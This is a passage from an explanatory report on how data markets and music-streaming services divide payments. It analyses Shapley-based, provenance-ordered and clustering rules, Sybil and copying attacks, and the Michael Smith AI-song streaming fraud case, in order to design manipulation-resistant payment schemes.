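| Copier | 0.085 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Poisoner | 0.018 | −0.014 | −0.009 |

Under the ordinary value, the owner earned less than each of the five providers who had altered its images or trained generators on them. The graph raised the owner's share of the total from 12% to 65% and removed the copier's pay. In a test on photographs, the copier's value similarly fell from 0.074 to −0.005. The weights added little protection because the graph had already removed the copier's gain. On the digits, they mainly moved money from the provider of altered images to the generators, although nobody's data had changed.

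All the data in this test came from one owner, so it couldn't show whether an owner gains by declaring copies of its own data. With equal weights an owner does gain, because the rule is then the precedence Shapley value. Giving copies larger weights can reduce the gain. If two owners hold the same data and one declares a copy with weight w, the honest rival receives w/(1 + 2w), which is 1/3 when w is 1 and 0.47 when w is 8. As w grows, the rival's share approaches the 1/2 it would have received without the copy. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that an unlimited weight on a player that nobody has to follow forces that player to arrive last.

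### When the record is wrong

Both rules take the order as given. Suppose A made a dataset worth 1 and B copied it. The table shows what happens when the records are right, missing or reversed.

| What the records show | A | B, one account | B, two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B copied A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No connection | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A copied B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A copier who gets the order reversed collects the whole value, twice what the same copy would earn under the ordinary Shapley value, and the creator gets nothing. The creator still does better on average with ordered payments than with equal treatment if the records are right more often than they are reversed. But a copier can take half without forging anything by keeping its source out of the records, because the payer then treats it as an independent supplier.

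Independent suppliers of the same data receive 1/2 each, as they should, provided the payer doesn't order them by date. If A collected the data in March and B collected the same data in April without seeing A's, a rule that ranks by upload date would pay B nothing. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about two people who claim the same discovery, arguing that the three possible histories should lead to very different payments.

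Ordered groups can also give an honest supplier a reason to hide its sources. Suppose E's scans are useless until D cleans them, and the cleaned scans match images that A supplied independently. D's data came from E's, so it goes in the second group and D earns nothing. If D lists the cleaned scans as original data, it earns 1/2. Under a graph that requires only that E arrive before D, D would earn 1/3, which is fairer but still less than D could earn by lying.

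Arriving first is an advantage only when contributions overlap. Zheng and colleagues show that if two neighbouring groups X and Y trade places, the amount of money that moves between them is the size of

$$I=v(U\cup X)+v(U\cup Y)-v(U)-v(U\cup X\cup Y).$$

When the datasets are identical, I is 1 and each supplier wants to be first. When both are necessary, I is −1 and each wants to be second. For example, a developer may need both a book and its translation to train a translation model. The book comes first and adds nothing by itself, so the translator receives the whole payment and the author receives nothing, even if the records are accurate. The ordinary Shapley value would pay each of them 1/2.

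### Payments under uncertain evidence

If the evidence is inconclusive, a payer can average over the possible histories. When A and B hold identical data and A was first with probability 0.8, A receives 0.8 of the payment and B receives 0.2. If the payer knows only that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, Zheng and colleagues would report a range for each supplier, 0.5 to 0.8 for A and 0.2 to 0.5 for B. The payer could pay each supplier its minimum and hold the remaining 0.3 until better evidence arrives.

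Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, put a number on each arrow for the strength of the evidence, so that an order which contradicts it becomes less likely instead of impossible. They compare this with a conference's cut-off date for prior work, which treats two papers posted a day apart quite differently. With evidence of strength ω that A came first, A receives

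$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\omega}},$$

where β controls how heavily the rule penalises contradictions. If ω is 1, A receives 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.95 when β is 3. The data can't determine β, which Lee and colleagues regard as the evaluator's preference, so they recommend reporting payments for a range of values. That works for an analysis, but a payer has to settle on one, and A and B will disagree about which.

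### What the records would have to prove

The payer usually supplies the order, and Zheng and colleagues propose that it do so before anyone sees the payments. They note that the firm running a market may also contribute data to it, and would then be ranking itself against its suppliers. In another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, which credited the inputs of an income-prediction model, ChatGPT suggested some of the arrows. Changing a single arrow usually altered the credit by less than 5% overall, but a few arrows had much larger effects. A payer could run the same check on a data market to decide which claims of origin to audit first.

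To justify paying B nothing, the payer needs records showing that B's data came from A's, not from a common source or B's own work, and that A's data didn't come from B's. An upload date proves only that an account held the data by then, so a thief who registers a dataset before its author does has a genuine earlier date. A log of how someone collected the data, or a recipe that turns A's files into B's, would be stronger evidence. If the payer can establish that someone copied but not who, it can group the suspected copies, as Burnat and Davidson propose.

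The records also have to be complete, since a copier whose link to the original is missing would be treated as an independent supplier. They have to define what counts as one contribution, because a supplier can still gain credit within a group by registering one dataset as several. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't by itself prevent manipulation of timestamps, origins or the boundaries between contributions.

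Software that logs every step of a training pipeline, such as Google's TensorFlow Extended, can provide much of this evidence when one company runs all the steps. It can't record what happened to a file before a supplier uploaded it, which is usually when copying occurs in an open market.

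## Grouping suspected copies before paying

A payer may be able to tell that two datasets match without knowing which came first. It can then treat them as a single player. Burnat and Davidson built a payment rule, the quotient semivalue, on this idea. It is named after the quotient game, in which groups of the original players act as players. Game theorists have studied such groups for decades, and *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) mentions the Owen value of 1977 as one way to divide the value. In that work the groups are part of the game from the start, like the parties in a parliament, but in a data market the payer has to infer them from evidence that suppliers can tamper with.

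### How the rule works

The payer takes five steps:

1. It compares the submitted units of data, which can be single examples, documents or whole files, and links any two that seem to be the same thing. The evidence can be matching file fingerprints, high similarity scores, watermarks, licence records or dates.
2. It puts all units that are connected by links, directly or through a chain of other units, into one cluster.
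3. It replaces each cluster with a standard representative.
4. It computes a semivalue, such as the Shapley value, with the clusters as players.
5. It divides each cluster's pay among the identities whose data is in it.

If φ_k is the pay of cluster k and a_{i,k} is identity i's share of that cluster, the identity receives

$$p_i=\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\varphi_k .$$

If the model trains on every unit in a cluster, a supplier could submit ten copies of an image and the model would train on that image ten times. To limit this, the payer can drop exact duplicates, keep a fixed number of units per cluster, give every cluster the same total weight in training, or keep only units with a recorded original source.

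In the X-ray example, A and B hold the same images, so the payer links them and keeps one copy. In the resulting two-player game, the cluster earns 4.5 and C earns 7.5. If A and B share the 4.5 equally, each gets 2.25. If one owner has both accounts, the copy brings no gain, because the owner would have earned the same 4.5 with one account. If the accounts belong to strangers, each loses a tenth of the 2.5 they would get under the ordinary Shapley value, and that money goes to C. Under the similarity penalty, the strangers would have received at most 1.25 each.

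### Why the players have to change

Burnat and Davidson justify replacing accounts with clusters by proving that no rule can both pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and ensure that no owner gains from extra identities. The proof uses only the earlier game in which splitting raises an owner's pay from 1/2 to 2/3, so the theorem holds even if adding data never lowers a set's value and every set is worth 0 or 1.

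When there are n owners and the splitter uses k identities, the manipulation gain in such games is nk/(n + k − 1), the formula given earlier. Burnat and Davidson computed the exact payments for two to six owners and two to six identities, and the results matched the formula to three decimal places. Averaged over the number of owners, the gain was 1.56 with two identities and 2.58 with six. Under the raw Banzhaf value, the corresponding gains were 1 and 0.19.

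The theorem applies only to payments over reported identities. The quotient rule avoids it by not paying accounts their exact Shapley values, so the two strangers in the X-ray example receive 2.25 instead of 2.5.

### When extra identities gain nothing

The rule is exactly false-name-proof against a manipulation if the clusters are stable and the division is neutral. Clusters are stable if the manipulation changes neither the clusters nor their representatives. The division is neutral if the owner's identities together hold the same share of each cluster as the owner would have held with a single identity.

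If the clusters are stable, the payer computes the same pay for each cluster as before, and if division is neutral, the owner gets the same fraction of that pay. The owner's total therefore can't change under any semivalue.

An owner can break the stability of the clusters by altering a copy until the payer no longer links it to the original, so that the copy forms a new cluster and earns its own pay. An owner can break neutral division by adding a copy to a cluster that also contains a stranger's data. Suppose that A and B are strangers in the X-ray example and A uploads its images again from a second account. The cluster still earns 4.5, but three identities now share it equally, so A's owner gets 3 instead of 2.25, a manipulation gain of 3/2.25 = 1.33. Grouping prevents A's owner from gaining at C's expense, but not at B's.

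Because one owner with two matching accounts looks the same as two strangers, the payer can't tell from the data which division is right.

### Four sources of error

In practice, neither condition holds perfectly. Burnat and Davidson therefore prove a general bound on what an owner can gain:

$$\text{gain}\le A+L+D+2K\eta .$$

- A is allocation leakage, the extra pay an owner gets because its identities hold a larger share of a cluster than before. In the example with the stranger, it is 4.5 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 0.75.
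- L is escaped mass, the pay of clusters that contain the owner's data and have no counterpart in the honest market.
- D is drift, the change in the pay of the clusters that do have a counterpart.
- The last term covers estimation. K is the number of clusters after the manipulation, and η is the largest error in any cluster's estimated pay.

The bound can be far above the real gain because it adds changes that partly cancel. Suppose A competes only with C and uploads an altered copy that the payer fails to link to the original. The original's pay falls from 4.5 to 2.5, so D is 2, and the copy earns 2.5, so L is 2.5. The bound is 4.5, but the owner gains only 0.5.

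Sampling errors alone can make the bound too weak to be useful. With ten clusters, each with an error of up to 1% of the total value, the last term is 20% of the total, more than the average honest supplier would earn in a market of eight.

The theorem doesn't cover an owner who causes the payer to merge several of that owner's honest clusters. It also doesn't apply to normalised payments unless the total of the raw scores stays fairly stable. A separate result limits the harm to honest suppliers. If replacing the data with representatives changes the value of every set of clusters by at most Δ, no cluster's pay changes by more than 2Δ. This bound covers the cluster's total pay but not each member's share.

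### The test market

Burnat and Davidson tested the rule on DataMarket-Gym, the simulated market they also used to produce their figures for shell companies. One supplier manipulates and the others are honest. In the main test, eight suppliers each held 60 artificial examples for training a simple classifier. The table shows the average manipulation gain over 50 random versions of the market. The similarity evidence linked examples with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The source records included an identifier that a copy keeps from its original.

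| Attack | Shapley by account | Clusters from similarity | Clusters from source records | Clusters from true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure split into three | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies on extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies on extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering removed the gain from copying. Burnat and Davidson attribute the small shortfall below 1 to sampling noise, but it is four times the standard error, and noise should mostly average out over 50 runs. Results for copying were similar with six suppliers and with easier or harder classification tasks.

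Clustering stopped the pure split only when the payer knew the true owners, because the three parts share no examples that could link them. A flat price per example would also have stopped it (a gain of 1.00), but under that price copying had a gain of 1.77.

Raw Banzhaf values over accounts deterred both attacks without any evidence, with gains of 0.93 for the split and 0.70 for the copies. However, these values don't add up to the value produced.

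On real data, Burnat and Davidson tested four suppliers with 50 examples each over ten runs. Under the Shapley value, submitting near-copies produced a gain of 1.72 for news articles but only 1.07 for photographs. The gain was probably smaller for photographs because each supplier held a different class of object, and suppliers gain from copying when their data overlaps with their rivals'. Clustering by true ownership brought both gains to 1.00.

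### Why false links do more harm than missed ones

A looser similarity threshold catches more copies but can also make splitting more profitable. In the eight-supplier market, lowering the threshold to 0.85 raised the gain from a pure split to 1.84, compared with 1.60 under the Shapley value without clustering. The loose threshold linked honest suppliers to the splitter, and each of the splitter's accounts then took an equal share of the merged cluster's credit.

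Burnat and Davidson separated the two kinds of mistake by starting from the true owners, deleting some correct links at random and adding some false ones. The table shows the gain from near-copies with equal division inside clusters; without clustering, the gain was 1.71.

| Share of correct links deleted | No false links | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.46 |
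| 40% | 1.13 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Missing 40% of the correct links does little harm, but at a false-link rate of 20% the rule is already worse than no defence. Two accounts are grouped together if any chain of links connects them, so losing one link often changes nothing. But one false link is enough to join two accounts with different owners, along with every account connected to either. In a market of ten accounts, three of which share an owner, 42 pairs have different owners, so a false-link rate of 5% per pair produces about two false links.

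In the limit, all the accounts fall into one cluster and each receives the same payment. An owner with three of the ten accounts then gets 3/10 instead of 1/8, which is 2.4 times as much and close to the 2.46 in the table.

### Dividing a cluster's pay

Much of the damage comes from equal division, so Burnat and Davidson tried two alternatives. One divides a cluster's pay according to how many distinct examples each identity contributed after the payer removed duplicates, and the other divides it according to true ownership. With 20% false links, both reduced the gain from near-copies from 1.80 to 1.38 in a smaller set of runs. For the pure split, counting examples reduced the gain from 1.82 under equal division to 0.84.

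Suppose a contributor splits 60 examples evenly across three accounts, and the payer wrongly groups those accounts with a stranger who has 60 examples. Dividing the group's pay equally among the accounts gives the splitter three quarters, while dividing it by number of examples gives the splitter half, however many accounts it uses. The count must exclude duplicates, because otherwise the splitter could upload all 60 examples from each account and get credit for 180 of the 240 uploads.

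Counting distinct examples is difficult when a splitter and a stranger both submit the same one, because the payer keeps one copy and has to decide who owns it. If it divides the credit among the accounts that submitted the example, a splitter can again earn more by using extra accounts. If it credits the earliest upload, it needs reliable dates, but it grouped the copies because it didn't know who came first. Burnat and Davidson therefore recommend counting only where ownership of the distinct examples is clear and an attack can't change it.

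### Why images and text need different thresholds

The payer needs a similarity threshold high enough to keep unrelated owners apart and low enough to catch altered copies. Burnat and Davidson estimate the usable range from two lower limits and one upper limit. The first lower limit is the similarity that 90% of honest pairs in the same class stay below. The second, the chaining limit, is the lowest threshold at which fewer than 10% of the clusters in a simulated market mix different owners. The upper limit is the similarity that 90% of near-copies exceed.

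| Data | Honest pairs | Chaining limit | Near-copies | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.9998 | 0.88–1.00 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.9998 | 0.78–1.00 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84–0.92 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.78–0.92 |

Two news articles rarely resemble each other closely, yet the chaining limit for them is high. Two suppliers with 50 articles each have 2,500 pairs between them. If only one pair in a thousand passes the threshold, the payer can expect two or three false links. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of articles per supplier, so a threshold that works in a small trial may put all the suppliers in a large market into one group.

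The upper limits differ because of how the test made its near-copies. A pre-trained network turned each photograph or text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and Burnat and Davidson added random noise of the same size, 0.02, to every number. The image vectors have a length of about 28 and the text vectors a length of 1, so the noise was about 1.6% of the vector's length for photographs and about 39% for text. A threshold of 0.95 therefore caught the altered photographs but missed the altered articles, where the gain was 1.78. This difference is weak evidence of how much a real paraphrase or a cropped photograph would change the vector, so a payer would have to measure that on realistic copies.

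Burnat and Davidson predicted the range for STL-10 before running the attack there. The gain was 2.00 at thresholds up to 0.65, 1.70 at 0.75 and 1.00 from 0.80 upwards, as predicted. But near-copies also had a gain of 1.00 in this market under the plain Shapley value, so there was no profitable attack to stop. The test confirms the threshold at which clustering stops doing harm. The evidence that clustering stops copying on real data comes from the three datasets used to develop the method.

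The right threshold also depends on the network that produces the similarity scores. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six text networks on the same sentence pairs. Pairs that scored about 0.8 had an average human similarity rating of 0.763 out of 1 with one network and 0.189 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of all pairs with one network and 84.5% with another, so a payer that switched networks without adjusting its threshold could merge most of its suppliers. Tacheny fits a curve that converts each network's scores into human ratings. After this conversion, people also rated 79% to 86% of the pairs above 0.8 at least 0.8, compared with 29% to 73% before.

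A payer could also avoid choosing a single threshold. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes this for news feeds, where campaigns post many versions of one message. At each threshold, the paper's simplest rule groups items that have the same neighbours and gives each group the same total weight. It then averages the weights over all thresholds up to a maximum distance. Suppose a feed contains two unrelated posts, and whoever wrote one of them adds a variant whose distance from the original is a tenth of the maximum. For a tenth of the thresholds, the two versions count as separate and together hold 2/3 of the weight. For the rest, they count as one group and hold 1/2. Their average total rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on such gains that doesn't depend on the number of variants. However,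 the weights ignore quality, so a data market would still need a semivalue to measure what each group is worth.

### Linking accounts to their owners

Similarity scores can't reveal a pure split, so the payer needs evidence about the accounts, such as shared payment details, licence records or patterns of behaviour. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper on peer-to-peer networks, showed that without a central authority to certify identities, false ones are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Ordinary source records don't help because the two halves of a dataset have different sources, and such records are often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, declare their training datasets.

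Some consumer marketplaces already collect evidence that could link accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to obtain a trader's identity document, payment account details and business registration before the trader can sell, according to a guide by Ireland's consumer regulator (CCPC, *The Digital Services Act*). A data market that collected the same details could group two shell companies that share a bank account. An owner who registered each company with a different director and bank would still appear to be several owners.

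Full identity checks also expose suppliers who want to stay anonymous. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes an alternative, a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person only one. The credential shows a service only that it is valid and, if the holder agrees, that it has not been used there before. This would stop one person from opening ten accounts with credentials from a single issuer, but it would not stop a firm from having ten employees open one each.

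### Finding copies without seeing the data

Comparing suppliers' data normally requires seeing all of it, which federated learning is designed to avoid. *Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares protected tags instead. Each client computes a fingerprint H(m) of every record m and disguises it by raising it to a random power r. A separate key server raises the result to a secret power k, and the client then removes r to get the tag H(m)^k. Identical records produce identical tags, so the training server can find duplicates without seeing any record.

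The protocol is meant to avoid training on the same text twice, and it assumes that the clients are honest and that the two servers don't share information. Its implementation finds only exact duplicates, so a client copying data for payment could avoid detection by changing one character. The training server also learns which clients hold the same records, which may itself be sensitive when, for example, two hospitals share a patient. The running time is manageable, at least for exact matches. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024) reports that the faster of its two protocols took about 19 minutes for 50 clients when 30% of their data was duplicated.

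### Honest suppliers merged by mistake

A payer who groups sellers by how similar their data is could mistake independent sellers for copies. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, searched 1.85 million published medical figures for near-matches to the images in a public test set. They inspected all 20 images that their stricter detector flagged, and at most one might have been a real copy. The other matches were the same kind of scan, taken from the same angle, of different patients. Two hospitals that sell chest X-rays could therefore be grouped together even if neither has seen the other's data.

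How much the hospitals would lose depends on which data the payer keeps to represent the cluster. Suppose each hospital's images are worth 1 and the two sets together are worth 2. If the payer removes only exact duplicates, the cluster is worth 2 and each hospital still gets 1. If the payer keeps only one hospital's worth of images, the cluster is worth 1 and each gets 1/2. Suppliers whose data differ in quality can lose even when the payer keeps all the data, because dividing the payment equally or by count ignores quality.

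Grouping also gives cheaters a new way to profit. Suppose a hospital's images are worth 6, and a stranger uploads slightly altered versions with the wrong diagnoses. Comparing only the images would link the two accounts. If the payer keeps only the hospital's version and divides the pay equally, the stranger gets 3 for data that would make the model worse. The stranger would get much less under the ordinary Shapley value, which measures each account's own contribution. Comparing the diagnoses too would prevent this particular attack, and an appeals process in which the hospital could show how it collected its images would help with others.

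Burnat and Davidson suggest checking in advance whether the usable range of thresholds is wide enough and whether a simulated market mixes few owners. If either check fails, the payer should rely on provenance records or pay by account.

### Costs and attackers who adapt

Grouping saves computation only if it produces few clusters. In the main test, the honest market had eight players. If the payer treated each of the 480 examples as a separate unit and most were unique, the game would have nearly 480 players. Each sampled arrival order requires a new model for every player who joins, so the 256 orders used in the test would require about 123,000 models instead of 2,048. The same problem affects Burnat and Davidson's proposal to combine clustering with the Faithful Group Shapley Value, which pays suppliers unit by unit. In their exploratory test with eight suppliers and 100 examples each,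 one run on news articles took 2 hours and 19 minutes, and the matching run on photographs had not finished after four hours.

The attacks in DataMarket-Gym are fixed templates, and Burnat and Davidson leave open what a supplier would do if it chose the most profitable attack. A supplier who knows that the threshold is 0.95 can alter its copies until they score 0.94. One who doesn't know can upload copies with different amounts of noise and see which earn money. The payer could lower the threshold, but the chaining limit determines how far it can go before it merges honest suppliers.

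## Fake listeners and split artists in streaming revenue

In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with fraudulently collecting more than $10 million in music royalties. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, uploaded them to services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and had automated accounts stream them billions of times. He had as many as 10,000 of these accounts at a time.

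In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation of his streaming royalties. He had 1,040 accounts, each could play about 636 songs a day, and a stream earned about half a cent. That came to $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Each account earned about $95 a month, while an individual subscription cost about $10. The money came out of other musicians' pay, because the services put a percentage of their revenue into a pool and divide it in proportion to streams.

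Like the data supplier who alters copies until they fall below a similarity threshold, Smith tried to stay under the services' fraud-detection limits. A song with a billion plays would have attracted attention, so he spread the streams over thousands of songs. "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams," he wrote to two accomplices in 2018. An AI music company then agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, which he released under invented artist names such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Event". WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, describes the same method of streaming millions of AI songs a few thousand times each.

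Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors wanted a sentence closer to four years. The estimate of his takings fell to just over $8 million in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). He must return about that much, according to Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026).

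The supply of AI songs has grown since then. The French streaming service Deezer received about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. By April it was receiving almost 75,000 a day, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the number was nearly 90,000 by October, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

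AI tracks attract only 1–3% of Deezer's streams, but up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. AI tracks therefore received at most about a third of the fake streams. These figures cover only the fraud that Deezer detects. Deezer pays no royalties on the streams it identifies as fraudulent, and it sells its detection technology to other companies.

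### Dividing a subscriber's fee

Besides improving detection of this kind of fraud, streaming services could change how they divide the money, for example by using the Shapley value. In *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms*, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2024) treat the artists as players. A set of artists is worth the total fees of the listeners who heard only artists in that set. If a listener plays only A and B, the fee counts towards the value of A and B together, but not towards the value of either alone.

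Count each fee as 1 and write L_j for the set of artists that listener j heard. The value function and the resulting Shapley value of artist i are

$$v(S)=\bigl|\{\,j: L_j\subseteq S\,\}\bigr|,\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{j:\,i\in L_j}\frac{1}{|L_j|}.$$

The rule divides each listener's fee equally among the artists that listener heard. The fee counts only when all of those artists are included, and the Shapley value divides such a gain equally among them. Unlike the royalty schemes for training data, this rule needs only the listening records, with no sampling or extra models.

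Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero also consider a more generous value function, in which a set of artists earns the fee of every listener who heard at least one of them. It gives the same Shapley payments. For a single listener, the first value function is the earlier game in which every part is necessary, and the more generous one is the game in which any part is enough.

The table compares this equal split with two other rules. Pooled sharing, which the indictment describes, divides all the money in proportion to total streams. Own-stream sharing, usually called the user-centric method, divides each listener's fee in proportion to that listener's own streams. Each of the three listeners pays $18, of which the service keeps $6 and pays out $12.

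| | Artist A | Artist B | Artist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams by listener 1 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Streams by listener 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Streams by listener 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pay under pooled sharing | $18 | $9 | $9 |
| Pay under own-stream sharing | $9 | $7 | $20 |
| Pay under the equal split | $6 | $12 | $18 |

Under pooled sharing every stream earns 30 cents, so A receives $18 although its only listener's fee added $12 to the pool. Under own-stream sharing, C earns $12 from listener 3's ten plays. Under the equal split, B earns as much from listener 1 as A does, with a third of the plays. Extra plays by the same listener earn nothing under the equal split, so artists have no reason to release many short songs. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero mention that incentive as a concern about paying by the stream.

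### Three tests for a payment rule

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, took the Smith case as their starting point and defined three tests:

- A rule is fraud-proof if adding fake listeners never raises the total pay of any group of artists by more than the fees of those listeners.
- It is bribery-proof if changing what k existing subscribers play never raises any group's total pay by more than k fees. An artist who pays subscribers' fees in return for streams then can't make a profit.
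- It is Sybil-proof if a group of artists receives exactly the same total when it rearranges its streams under more or fewer names. Each listener must play the group as often as before, and all other streams must stay the same.

The fraud and bribery tests cover groups of artists because one owner, like Smith, may collect payments under thousands of artist names. If the service keeps part of the fees, a payment rule can pass either test and fail the other.

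Pooled sharing fails both. Suppose artist C opens a fourth account for $18 and uses it to stream its own songs 360 times. The pool grows to $48, and each stream earns 10 cents. C's pay rises from $9 to $39, a profit of $12 after the fee, while A's pay falls from $18 to $6 and B's from $9 to $3. C could also pay listener 3's fee in return for 370 plays instead of 10. Its pay would rise to $29.25, a gain of $20.25 for a bribe of $18. In a large market, a fake account pays for itself once it streams more than 1/α times as much as the average listener, where α is the share of revenue that the service pays out. At the usual share of 65–70%, the threshold is about one and a half times the average.

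Own-stream sharing and the equal split both resist fake accounts and bribes because they divide each fee separately. A fake account returns at most $12 of the $18 it costs, and a bribe redirects at most $12.

| Rule | Fraud-proof | Bribery-proof | Sybil-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled sharing | No | No | Yes |
| Own-stream sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal split (Shapley) | Yes | Yes | No |
| ScaledUserProp | Yes | Yes | Yes |

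Ghosh and colleagues propose a new rule, ScaledUserProp, as a compromise between pooled and own-stream sharing. They also tried eight methods for combining people's preferred budgets into one, such as taking the median. One is the same as own-stream sharing, and the other seven fail all three tests.

Pooled sharing also passes a stricter version of the Sybil test, in which pay may depend only on the total number of streams, not on who played them. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that passes this version and treats all artists alike. A rule that resists fake accounts must therefore depend on who listened.

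### One artist under two names

The Shapley rule fails the Sybil test because an artist can raise its payout by splitting into two names. If a listener hears two artists, each receives 1/2 of the payout from that listener's fee. If one artist releases half its songs under a second name and the listener plays both names, the payout is split three ways and the owner of both names collects 2/3. Ghosh and colleagues use this example in their proof.

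The paper's definition requires equal pay before and after the split. This is stricter than false-name-proofness because it also excludes rules under which splitting loses money. The equal-split rule fails both tests because the owner gains from splitting. The theorem and its proof show that this rule doesn't meet all the manipulation tests, although the paper's introduction suggests that it does.

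In the table, B would raise its pay from $12 to $16 by splitting into two names, if listeners 1 and 2 each play both names. A's pay would fall from $6 to $4 and C's from $18 to $16. The manipulation gain on each fee follows the formula from the data markets, with the artists a listener hears in place of the owners. It is larger for listeners with broad tastes and disappears for a listener who hears only the artist who splits.

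Cheap AI songs would make this manipulation easy, even without bots. Suppose a real listener hears nine other artists and then a background playlist with one song from each of ten invented artists, all belonging to one owner. The owner would collect 10/19 of the payout, about 53%, instead of the 10% it would receive under one name. Under pooled or own-stream sharing, the ten streams would earn the same amount under one name or ten. Smith's invented names did not directly increase his royalties, because pooled sharing is Sybil-proof, but he needed them to hide the streams.

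A service could try to remove the gain from splitting by treating each payee as one player. But the payee is often a record company, as Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero point out. If a listener played a hundred of a label's artists, the label would then receive no more of that listener's fee than one independent musician the listener also played.

### Looking for fraud in the play counts

A service that pools revenue might try to detect fraud from its listening records. Ghosh and colleagues define a group of artists' suspicious profit as the most that any set of listeners could have added to the group's pay, minus those listeners' fees. The service then looks for a group of at most k artists with a high suspicious profit. The limit is necessary because a large enough group of honest artists with devoted fans could also have a high suspicious profit. Examining artists one at a time would miss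 an owner who spreads fake streams over many names.

They prove that deciding whether such a group exists is NP-hard. The proof relies on the known hardness of finding, in a network with two kinds of points, many points of one kind that connect to only a few of the other. In streaming, these would be many listeners who play only a few artists. As in the voting games, this is a worst-case result. It also assumes that the service has only play counts, although real services can also check payment details and network addresses.

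Smith's case suggests that streaming fraud was hard to stop even after it was suspected. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, a distributor told him in 2018 that it had reports of streaming abuse, and a streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. He denied the allegations. The organisation that pays US songwriters' streaming royalties did not stop paying him until 2023.

### Limiting each listener's influence

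Rules that protect against fake accounts can pay some artists much more per stream than others. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a rule cannot be fraud-proof or bribery-proof if it always keeps the ratio between the highest and lowest pay per stream within a fixed limit. In the table, this ratio is 1 under pooled sharing, 4.4 under own-stream sharing and 6 under the equal split.

ScaledUserProp aims to reduce this inequality. Each listener directs money to artists in proportion to how much they listen, up to the full fee. If listener i plays T_i streams in total, w_ij of them by artist j, and there are n listeners who each pay 1, the rule is

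$$\text{pay}_j=\sum_i \min(\gamma T_i,\,1)\,\frac{w_{ij}}{T_i},\qquad\text{with }\gamma\text{ chosen so that}\quad \sum_i\min(\gamma T_i,\,1)=\alpha n .$$

In the example, listener 1 reaches the limit, so the full $18 goes to A and B. The other $18 pays for the remaining 40 streams at 45 cents each. A and C receive $13.50 each, B receives $9, and the ratio falls to 2. The rule is identical to pooled sharing unless someone listens more than 1/α times the average, which is the point where a fake account would start to make a profit.

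People who listen little fund this. The service keeps $13.50 of listener 3's $18 and pays C the other $4.50, but it keeps nothing from listener 1.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the rules on the listening histories of about 583,000 people, which included 27 billion plays of 439,000 artists. They looked at pay per stream for the 100 best-paid and 100 worst-paid artists. ScaledUserProp was the fairest of the three fraud-proof rules, especially when the service kept a substantial share, and the equal split was the least fair. The new rule reduced the highest rates considerably but raised the lowest ones only gradually.

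In simulated markets with 10,000 listeners and 1,000 artists, ScaledUserProp again did best, but the equal split and own-stream sharing performed almost identically. The simulation had no artists who appealed mainly to heavy or light listeners, and in the real data these artists account for much of the difference between those two rules. These tests contained no fake accounts, so the evidence on fraud comes from the proofs. The tests also treat equal pay per stream as the ideal, which favours a rule designed to resemble pooled sharing.

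Fraudsters lose less under ScaledUserProp than under own-stream sharing. In a large market where the service keeps a third of each fee, the owner of a heavily used fake account loses a third of the fee under own-stream sharing. Under ScaledUserProp, the account directs its full fee to its owner, who almost breaks even, partly at other artists' expense. Any discount could then make the account profitable, and Smith used family plans because they cost less per account. The proofs assume that every account pays the same fee, so a service with discounts would have to limit each account's influence to what that account paid.

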